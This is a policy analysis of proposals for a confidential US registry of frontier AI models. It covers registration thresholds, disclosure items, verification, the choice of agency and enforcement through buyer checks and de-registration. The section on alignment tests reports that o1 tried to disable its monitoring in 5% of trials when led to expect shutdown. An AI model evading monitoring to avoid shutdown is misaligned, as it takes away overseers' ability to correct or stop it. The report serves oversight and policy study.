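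A threshold based on perplexity would take account of better training methods, which a compute threshold ignores. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered perplexity a better guide than compute alone for this reason. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures helps competitors, but keeping registry entries confidential would reduce this problem.

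The most important of Kaplan's three objections is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards. Anthropic rates models on an internal index built from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on this index, against o3's 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reported that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

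Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparisons are rough because the companies measured loss on different data and Anthropic did not test every model under the same settings. They are still also evidence against the 20% rule for model families, because a developer could greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning without increasing its size, data or total compute by 20%, and then report only a new name.

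Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Both objections matter less for registration, because a company has a strong incentive to evade a rule that would halt its research but much less incentive to redesign its training to avoid filing a confidential form.

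Kaplan would track loss alongside other measures: the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would give officials more information, but they are better suited to the contents of a registry entry than to deciding who must file one, because developers need a rule they can apply without an outside assessment.

### Companies instead of models

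Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating large developers as companies. For instance, the law could apply to any firm that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development. It would cover Anthropic and its unreleased models, however little compute each Claude model used. Small firms would be exempt, and lawmakers would not have to revise the threshold each time training became cheaper. The approach also suits risks that come from how a company works, such as poor security or careless use of its own models in research.

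A list of companies could miss a small firm with a very capable model. As training becomes more efficient, a firm with modest spending might build a model that only the largest developers could have built a few years earlier, or adapt an open-weight model to a dangerous use. Model C's developer, for example, might be a start-up with ten staff. A hospital or bank also couldn't use the list to check whether a particular model was registered.

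A legislature could combine the two approaches. Large developers would register as companies, as New York will require of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and then file an entry for each family of models they release. Smaller developers would register only models that exceeded a compute threshold or had demonstrated ability in a high-risk field. The uncertain cases would then mostly involve small firms, which are least able to pay for the tests that determine whether they have to register.

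## What would a developer disclose, and who could see it?

A developer whose model meets the threshold would have to describe it to the government. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues listed what the description should contain in one sentence. McKernon and colleagues wrote more than twenty pages on the subject in 2024, and Hadfield again used one sentence in 2026.

| Item | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
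| Company identity | Not listed | Legal name and structure, address, registration number, contacts | Not listed |
| Size | Yes | Total and active parameters | Number of parameters |
| Compute | Only as a possible measure of size | Total for all stages of training | Training compute |
| Training data | Description | Number of tokens (within 5%) and types of data | Quantity, nature and sources |
| Architecture | Training methods only | High-level description | Not listed |
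| Hardware | Not listed | Total capacity; own site or named cloud provider | Not listed |
| Security | Not listed | Measures protecting weights, data and code | Not listed |
| Tests and results | Known capabilities | Methods, scores and known weaknesses | Tests run; known capabilities and risks |
| Uses | Not listed | Main purposes and major alternative uses | Not listed |
| Monitoring | Not listed | What the developer tracks after release and how it responds | Not listed |

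The two short lists are outlines, so Hadfield wouldn't necessarily leave out an item that is missing from them. For example, any registry has to record who is responsible for a model. But the lists differ over training data. McKernon and colleagues include its provenance in their summary, then advise in the body of the report against asking for sources or copyright status at first. Companies treat their data as a competitive advantage, and naming the sources could expose them to lawsuits, so asking for this information might delay the whole registry. Hadfield, who co-wrote that report, includes the sources in the 2026 list.

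Under all three designs, developers would give the registry descriptions and keep the weights and data files themselves. The 2024 design also leaves out data centre locations, which could help saboteurs. Under that design, developers should describe a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and other components) in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models, but not enough to copy it. For example, the developer of GPT-3 could report that it has 96 layers of a certain type without giving their exact configuration.

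Developers would report only the tests they had chosen to run, and would not have to pass any of them. McKernon and colleagues would require particular tests once researchers have developed better ones. Hadfield adds that having to report would make companies keep good internal records of what they are building and what they know about it.

### What officials could do with an entry

On the 2024 form, developers would tick the categories of training data they used, such as text, video, labelled images of people, recordings of human voices, genetic data and data on the toxicity of chemicals. If a developer ticked the last two, an official would know to look closely at its weapons-related tests and could check whether the lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied.

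The number of tokens also helps officials check the other figures. For the invented model B, the rule of thumb gives about 1.44 × 10^26 operations. If its developer reported 9 × 10^25, at least one of its figures for parameters, tokens or compute would probably be wrong. A reported total above 1.44 × 10^26 would be less suspicious, because the developer might have trained on the same text more than once or added reinforcement learning.

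Hadfield's 2026 list would also show officials where the data came from. They could ask whether a company had the right to use a set of medical records, or whether the training data included questions from a test that the model later passed. A model trained on those questions scores higher than it should. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions.

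The 2024 design has four groups of tests, covering capability, safety, security and alignment. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its users intend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes one such result, which OpenAI published for its model o1. When testers led o1 to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal and that someone was monitoring it, the model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. An official with results like this for each new version could see whether the rate was rising and ask what the developer had done about it.

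Officials would learn more from results on individual questions than from an average. Suppose two models both score 60% on a test about growing viruses, but one fails the steps that novices usually get wrong, while the other fails only questions of terminology. The second model is more worrying. Hadfield also imagines a developer disclosing a dangerous ability that its rivals have not yet tested for. Officials could then ask the rivals to test for it, but would have to avoid revealing whose entry prompted the request.

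Officials could read the security section alongside the test results. If a model is good at helping people make pathogens and its weights are poorly protected, the developer needs to improve the protection before someone steals the weights. McKernon and colleagues want governments to adopt a common scale for security, such as the levels that the think tank RAND has defined for model weights. Without one, officials would have to compare companies using descriptions like "strict access controls" and "robust safeguards". Nuclear power plants already file security plans with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

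Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year, because they could weaken the security around a model, or open new access to it, long after release. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would burden developers while adding little information, and annual updates would leave the registry out of date.

### A confidential register with a public lookup

Only approved people in government would see full entries. Everyone else could use a public portal, which would show only whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. A hospital, for example, could look up a model by name before buying it.

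The hospital would learn little from either answer. "No" could mean that the developer had broken the law or that the model was below the threshold, so the hospital would still have to ask which. "Yes" would mean only that the developer had filed a form, but some buyers would probably think the government had found the model safe. McKernon and colleagues warn that weak safety tests can similarly persuade the public that a model is safe when nobody has shown that it is.

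They give several reasons for keeping the register private. Competitors could learn from a model's size, compute and design. Test results could show criminals which models help with a dangerous task and how to get around the safeguards. Companies that could see how close their rivals were might rush and neglect safety. A private register would also be quicker to set up, with fewer legal complications and less resistance from developers.

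Hadfield compares the registry to tax reporting. A tax office sees a company's accounts because it needs them to do its job, but that isn't a reason to make them public. Hadfield wants the government to be able to understand AI, and legislators who also want public transparency can pass separate rules for it.

This answers the charge that a confidential register rules out openness, but it is hard to reconcile with another argument for registration. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that it was not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have full information about such consequential technology. A confidential register would share that information with some officials but not with voters. McKernon and colleagues even count reduced public scrutiny among the advantages of a private register.

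### The case for publishing more

Transparency researchers want companies to publish much of what the registry would keep secret. Wan and colleagues found that the average score in their transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 index had new indicators and new companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But most of the companies scored in both years also dropped, Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. Some stopped disclosing information they had once published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations for training, but it gave no figure in 2025.

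Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics. They argue that policymakers, journalists, customers and investors all need the information, both to limit harm and to promote competition. IBM scored 95, so at least one company has found near-complete disclosure compatible with its business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies generally scored higher, so its example may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

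Companies have also promised little disclosure in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers and found that three had committed to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments. OpenAI's framework mentions working with government but does not specify what information the company would share.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* bases its case on historical examples. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A confidential register would have been an improvement because officials would have seen findings like these, but it would not have warned smokers. Officials who know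 about a danger may also do little about it. The first American rule on tobacco, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs, after companies had lobbied against anything stronger.

Outsiders can also catch problems that a registry's staff might miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that when companies publish their safety practices, independent experts can find breaches of the rules and weaknesses that the developers have overlooked.

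A legislature could make part of each entry public. The FDA publishes basic facts about each approved drug but keeps clinical trial data confidential. A model register could similarly publish the developer's name, the release date, the tests run and a summary of the results. Such a rule would still have to separate safety information from trade secrets, and companies might challenge it as compelled speech. Kolt and colleagues, whose scheme relies on the same separation, admit that the two overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

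### The risk of theft

A registry would put the secrets of every leading developer in one government database, and governments have failed to protect sensitive data and sites before. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China gained access to 22.1 million records. They also mention a nun and two pacifists who got past the guards at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and spent several hours there.

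To limit what a thief could steal, proponents mainly suggest collecting less information, with no model weights, training data or data centre addresses in the registry. For the information it does hold, they suggest following established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security. They also point out that governments already hold comparable secrets about nuclear plants and high-risk chemical factories.

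The reply is convincing for the models themselves, since anyone who wanted to steal one would still have to break into the developer's systems. It is less convincing for test results, which include successful attempts to bypass safeguards. Each developer holds these details for its own models, but the registry would hold them for all the leading models. A developer can make the stolen information less useful by fixing the weaknesses in a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

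A registry could reduce the risk by leaving the most detailed results with the developer and letting officials read them there. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending findings on hacking to a cybersecurity agency and those on pathogens to a biosecurity agency, because each has the relevant expertise. Dividing the findings this way would also limit what thieves could take in a single breach, but no one office would have the view of the whole field that Hadfield wants the registry to provide.

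### Checking whether an entry is true

Officials cannot directly confirm a developer's report that it used 9 × 10^25 operations. McKernon and colleagues' 10% margin for compute relies on an independent assessment, but they do not say who would make it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could start collecting developers' own test results within a year, but these results alone would provide very little confidence.

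Most governments that have addressed the problem also rely on companies to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six were binding, and only two of those required the company that built the model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act.

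The proposals rely mainly on penalties to deter false or incomplete entries. A penalty deters lying only if someone can discover the lie, which is much easier for some items than for others. Officials can look up a company's name and address in existing records. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. For compute, the 2024 form includes the name of any cloud provider the developer uses, so officials with the right legal powers could ask the provider how much computing it sold the developer. If the developer trained the model in its own data centre, no outside supplier could confirm the figure.

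Officials could still check whether such a developer's figures were plausible. Suppose the developer of model B reports a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of capacity, the cluster would need about six weeks to train the model. If it had opened only two weeks before training ended, the developer must have used other machines or reported a wrong number. The form has no field for training dates, but one would be easy to add.

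Training data is harder to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that regulators may need the dataset itself to verify what a developer says about personal information in it. Some proposals would let people ask whether a document was in the training data, but only someone with access to the data can tell whether the answers are right. A registry without the data would have to rely on complaints, for example from people who found their personal details in a model's output.

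Officials could check test results by repeating the tests, provided the developer had given them the same model that it sells. They could confirm that the models are the same by comparing *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A protected area of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, would compute a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again when customers use the model. The registry could store the hash without holding the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this method was one to four years away, and existing AI chips may not be secure enough for it.

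New chips could confirm more of the entry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that would let a company prove how much compute and data it had used, how many parameters the model had, and which tests the company had run and their results. These are among the main items on the 2024 form. If such chips were scarce, companies could use them only to test the finished model.

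A hash is little help if a company slightly alters a registered model and sells it under another name, because any change produces a different code. *Fingerprinting* methods instead record features of how a model computes, so that investigators can tell whether one model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares the storage these methods need for models of up to about a trillion parameters. The most compact fingerprint takes about 8 kilobytes and another about 400 megabytes, so a registry could easily store either. A fingerprint would help officials trace a model's origin but not check whether the developer had described its training data honestly.

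Stronger verification would require developers to disclose much of what the registry designs exclude. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which organisations with thousands of AI chips would have to declare what they own and how they use it, including weights, training data and code. Verifiers would check that the declarations were correct and complete. The scheme is meant for treaties between countries that may not trust each other, and developers would oppose a similar one in a domestic registry. A statute could instead leave the weights and data with the developer and let officials inspect them there, as inspectors already examine pathogens on site under the Federal Select Agent Program.

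## Which US agency should hold the registry?

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues named three departments that could house an American registry. The Department of Commerce handles technology standards and export controls. The Department of Energy, as they described it, monitors AI safety and advises on the safety of technology that the federal government buys. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. They suggested a secure office in one of these departments could run the registry at first. The registry might even start before Congress passed a new law, under existing laws on export controls and sensitive information.

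They didn't choose between the three options. The choice could last a long time, though, because they also expected the registry's staff to become the core of the government's expertise on AI. If Congress later decided to regulate models, the staff would be the obvious people to put in charge, since they would already know the companies and have read their entries, so a department that Congress picked for convenience could end up as the country's AI regulator.

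### What the agency would need

Five questions help in comparing the candidates:

- Does the agency have legal power to demand reports, or would it depend on companies' goodwill?
- Can it keep secrets, including test results that would help an attacker?
- Does it employ people who can tell whether a reported figure is plausible?
- Is it independent of the AI companies and of the White House?
- Does it have another mission that conflicts with the registry, such as promoting exports?

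Congress has dealt before with an agency that both promoted and regulated a technology. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation. In a 1974 law, Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave most of the remaining work to a body that later became part of the Energy Department.

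| Candidate | Power to demand reports | Secrecy | Technical staff | Independence | Conflicting mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: export-control bureau | Strong for exports, limited otherwise | Good | Some | Weak | Export policy |
| Commerce: AI testing centre | None of its own | Fair | Skilled but few | Weak | Needs companies' cooperation |
| Energy | None over private AI models | Best | Best | Weak | Develops AI with the companies |
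| Homeland Security | Limited | Mixed | Mostly cybersecurity | Weak | Few direct conflicts |
| New independent agency | Whatever Congress grants | Has to build it | Has to recruit them | Potentially strongest | None |

### Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export-control system. Its staff already handle licence applications that contain trade secrets, and they can investigate companies that break the rules. BIS also wrote the reporting rule for AI developers that the Biden administration proposed in 2024. But BIS is small for its workload. Congress gave it about $191 million in 2024 to oversee exports of everything from chips to aircraft parts.

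After the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, developers might hesitate to report a dangerous ability to BIS for fear that officials would use the report to block their foreign sales. While BIS restricts exports, its parent department, Commerce, has run a programme since July 2025 to promote exports of American AI. Commerce's handling of exports is also politically contested. The Senate Banking Committee plans to question the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 17 December amid inquiries into Nvidia and the diversion of its chips to China, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

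The department's other candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In 2024 it began testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under voluntary agreements. Its staff therefore know how to read the test results a registry would collect, but NIST is a standards body with no general power to demand them.

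CAISI also lacks money and a secure legal position. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a July 2026 critique, describes the centre as sidelined and short of resources and talent, and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had just left. In June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Lutnick's Commerce Department has already renamed the centre, and until such a bill passes, a Commerce Secretary can also reorganise it.

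The lack of staff would matter less for a registry than for a testing agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would bind developers only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. An agency running a registry could accept filings immediately and read them later, though if nobody read them, officials would know little more than they do now.

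### Energy

The Department of Energy has the strongest technical case. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they have classified networks, staff with security clearances and experts on the most dangerous uses of science. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the department for their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cites the department's supercomputers and its expertise in high-performance computing and national security research as reasons for the choice.

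The senators wanted the department to run tests, some of them classified, as well as keep a register. It could also demand a model's code, training data and weights. Within 360 days it would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The case for Energy is stronger if the department receives weights, which need the best security available, than if developers send only descriptions.

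Even the Department of Energy has had security failures: a nun and two pacifists broke into one of its uranium sites. The department also has a growing interest in the AI industry's success. It leads the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up research with AI, and in December 2025 it signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Giving it the registry would recreate some of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

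Biometric Update expected civil-liberties advocates and industry to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should approve AI products. A registry would not approve products, but the objection would become more serious if the registry's staff later grew into a regulator.

Congress could also divide the work between agencies. In *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026), an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats said that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. The Commerce Department could likewise keep the main registry and leave the most hazardous weapons-related results at an Energy Department laboratory, where officials with security clearances could read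 them.

### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has already run something like the proposed registry. From 2007 it required facilities with dangerous chemicals to report what they held, and facilities it judged high-risk also had to file security plans. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it.

In January 2024, hackers broke into the system that held chemical factories' reports to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned companies that they might have seen the security plans. The break-in weakens the comparison McKernon and colleagues draw between a registry of AI models and government records on chemical factories.

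CISA could still make good use of some entries. If several developers reported that their models had become much better at finding flaws in industrial software, CISA could warn power companies and hospitals. But another agency could pass those reports on to CISA, which has less experience evaluating large models than CAISI. None of the three main federal bills of late 2026 gives Homeland Security the lead.

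### A new independent agency

A new agency would have no exports to promote and no AI programme of its own. Congress could write secrecy rules specifically for the registry and pay the agency's engineers enough to compete with AI companies for staff. But the agency would start without staff or secure computers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

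The agency's leaders would have fixed terms and limits on dismissal, which are meant to protect them from the president, but such protections have weakened. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although its statute allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A month earlier, he had ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review.

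The White House also directs some AI oversight itself. Hashim and colleagues reported that its Task Force for Super Intelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. An office inside any of the three departments would probably have to follow the task force. A commission might resist for longer, but only if the courts protected its members.

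### Government staff or contractors

Whichever agency held the registry could pay a company to run it. McKernon and colleagues accept that this might be quicker and cheaper, because private firms already have the experts. They still want government staff to do nearly all the work, and they give two examples of outsourcing that went wrong.

The US government has relied on private credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P to judge the risk of bonds and other securities, and reliance on their ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency with strict standards could lose business. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Investigators later blamed shortcomings in that process for technical failures and crashes.

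In both cases the private firms judged whether something was safe, which the proposed registry would not do. A contractor that only stored the entries would have fewer chances to favour a client, although secrets could leak from it too. McKernon and colleagues argue more convincingly that outsourcing the early work would delay the government in building its own expertise. They want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write AI policy.

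The two examples apply more directly to the private testing that some bills in Congress propose. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations to assess their safety practices, much as banks hired rating agencies. To limit the conflict of interest, verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and the government could revoke their licences. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they remained independent.

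The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Hadfield's argument for a government-run registry doesn't rule out private testing, since her proposed regulatory markets would rely on licensed private firms. A government could reasonably keep the registry itself and license outsiders to run the tests, provided that developers couldn't choose the most lenient tester.

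### The move to Commerce

Bills in Congress have mostly favoured the Commerce Department. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* proposed an AI Safety Review Office and an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy in 2025, but according to Hashim and colleagues, all three main frontier AI bills placed a new regulator in Commerce by December 2026. The three bills still differ on who should test models. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations.

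The Commerce Department's main advantage is that it already houses CAISI, NIST's AI centre. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October 2026 that NIST set safety standards for frontier models. She had earlier co-sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law. Committee politics may also be a factor, since her committee oversees NIST and would keep its influence over the new rules.

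Sponsors have said more about the need for a federal law than about the choice of department. Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Those aims suit a department that works closely with business, but that closeness is also a reason to worry about its independence.

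### The proposed Under Secretary for AI Security

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This officer would receive developers' registrations and incident reports, maintain a public registry and license the private verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the bill. The registry would list large developers instead of individual models, and developers would have to disclose who owns them, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

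The bill creates this powerful position in a single line of its definitions, under which the Commerce Secretary appoints the officer. According to the July critique of the bill, the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. Without a confirmation hearing, senators would lose a chance to ask a nominee about ties to AI companies or willingness to resist political pressure.

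Another objection in the critique is that the bill provides no funding, no special hiring powers and very little authority to charge fees. An earlier draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given similar duties to CAISI. It would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. That is at least ten times what Congress allotted to CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The draft would also have let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

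The new office would also have to work quickly. If the July text became law on 1 March 2027, the under secretary would have until 28 August to issue three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. In those 180 days the Commerce Secretary would have to find an under secretary, who would then have to hire staff, publish draft rules, and respond to public comments. CAISI's existing staff could start sooner, but the July text doesn't mention the centre.

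The under secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so only Congress could expand the registry's coverage as training became more efficient.

Congress could fix the funding and the appointment process with a few added clauses. Separating the registry from the department's other interests would be harder, because the under secretary would answer to the same Commerce Secretary who promotes AI exports. A statute could reduce this conflict by giving the under secretary a fixed term and barring the department's trade officials from reading the entries.

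## How would registration be enforced?

A small registry office couldn't monitor everyone who sells AI models, so the designs rely on customers for much of the enforcement. Because it would be illegal to use a model that should have been registered but wasn't, a developer that failed to register would lose every customer that obeyed the law. McKernon and colleagues prefer this to depending on inspectors, noting that the number of auditors limits what even the Internal Revenue Service can enforce.

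Other American laws work the same way. A pharmacy must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before it dispenses a controlled drug. Many employers check new workers through E-Verify, a federal database of who may work in the United States.

The proposals differ over which customers would have to check. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues included individuals, companies and governments. McKernon and colleagues also allow for fines on individuals, but doubt that prosecuting ordinary chatbot users would be worth the public money. In 2026, Hadfield mentioned penalties only for commercial buyers.

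### How a buyer would check

Suppose a software company wants to build a legal research tool on a model called B. When B's developer registers the model, the registry gives it a unique identifier and lists it in a public database. The software company looks up the identifier before signing a contract.

The developer could also display a digital certificate, as secure websites do. A trusted authority issues a certificate to the site, and the visitor's browser checks it and shows a padlock. McKernon and colleagues want a similar symbol for registered models, and warn that it must be hard to counterfeit.

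The software company would then ask for a *warranty*, a promise in the contract that B is registered. The developer of a smaller model would instead promise that the model falls below the threshold, which would explain why it had no entry in the database. If the promise was false, the buyer could sue for its losses. The statute would still have to specify whether a buyer who relied on a false warranty could be fined.

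Hadfield suggests that buyers may need to keep checking a model's registration after the purchase, perhaps every time their software calls the model through an API. A busy service might make millions of calls an hour, so querying a government database live for each one would be slow and fragile. E-Verify, for example, was offline from 1 to 9 October 2025 because of a government shutdown, and for the whole of the 2018–19 shutdown, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. A certificate that lasted a day would avoid most of these problems. The buyer's software would renew it daily and keep the last valid one during an outage, though a suspended model could then stay in use for up to a day.

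McKernon and colleagues would delay the duty on buyers until 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, so that the government could explain it to the public.

### Fines

Businesses that used an unregistered model would pay fines that rose with the scale of use. The fine might be a small percentage of turnover for a minor violation and a substantial percentage for a major violation by a large organisation. Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount for each day of delay.

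The 2024 report does not specify the percentages but gives examples from other industries. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009, or 4.6% of its turnover, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover. These penalties are for much worse conduct than filing a form late, so they are a better guide to the maximum fine than to a typical one.

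A fine based on turnover has little effect on a firm without revenue. At 1%, a developer with sales of $40 billion would owe $400 million, while the ten-person start-up behind model C might owe nothing. A daily fine would work better for the start-up. Britain's company registry can fine overseas entities daily until they comply.

Legislators would also have to decide whether to penalise only businesses that knew they were using an unregistered model. American immigration law punishes employers only for *knowingly* hiring unauthorised workers, so employers acting in bad faith can plead ignorance. Hadfield's version avoids this by penalising buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, whatever they knew about it.

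### De-registration as an off-switch

In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed de-registration as the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. By 2026 Hadfield also saw it as a safety measure. Because every commercial buyer would have to keep checking the registry, officials could stop most lawful use of a model by suspending its entry, without needing access to the developer's computers.

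In Hadfield's example, one developer discloses that model B can take over industrial control systems with little human help, a danger its rivals haven't tested for. Officials suspend B's registry entry. Customers' software detects that the model's certificate is no longer valid, and the customers switch to another model.

But the other model may have the same ability. If officials suspend only B, they punish the one developer that ran the test, and other developers learn to avoid testing. If they suspend every comparable model, they halt products on suspicion alone. Officials could instead give B's developer a short deadline to add safeguards and give its competitors the same deadline to run the test. They would then suspend the models of any developer that missed the deadline. That would be fairer, but it would leave a dangerous model on sale for longer.

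The suspension in the example also needs a legal ground. The registration law would prohibit false filings but wouldn't require models to meet any safety standard, so a developer that honestly reported a dangerous ability wouldn't have broken it. Congress would have to define how much danger justifies a suspension, and the registry would then be making some of the same judgements as a licensing body.

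### Notice and appeal

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies act, counts a registration as a form of licence. Before withdrawing a registration, an agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply. It may skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

A registry statute could follow the same division. For incomplete or late filings, officials would send a notice, allow time for corrections, and suspend the entry only after a hearing. In an emergency, they could suspend an entry immediately, but the suspension would expire within, say, two weeks unless an independent judge extended it. The developer could appeal to a court in either case.

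Existing schemes suggest how long the deadlines might be. E-Verify gives workers eight working days to contest a mismatch, and those who do can keep their jobs while officials investigate, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021). But errors aren't always corrected, even when workers have the right to contest them. An evaluation found that E-Verify had wrongly flagged 0.8% of authorised workers; 0.3% successfully contested the result and the other 0.5% received a final rejection, according to the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify*.

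Businesses that depend on a model would need notice before losing access to it. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can't replace it immediately, because staff have to test the new one first. For an ordinary violation, the registry could stop new sales at once and give existing customers 90 days to switch to another model. In an emergency, it could block access for the general public but exempt named uses, such as the hospital's. The developer would have to notify customers, since the registry would not know who they were.

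If rules apply to whole model families, as in the 2024 design, suspending a flagship model might also suspend a small, harmless one. Officials should be able to suspend a single version, which would also let customers return to an earlier one.

### What bank checks and E-Verify catch

Hadfield compares buyers of AI models to banks, which must check that a business customer is properly registered, and to employers, which must check that a new worker is authorised to work. Both examples show that the government can make private firms carry out such checks, but they give less reason to think the checks catch many evaders.

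Banks check who their customers are and where their money comes from. Criminals respond by *structuring*, or splitting a large transaction into smaller ones that the bank doesn't automatically report. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system. That figure reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and nobody knows how much crime the checks deter. A registry check would also be simpler, since the buyer would only need to look up an entry. But a developer could use a similar trick by selling several models just below the compute threshold and linking them in one product.

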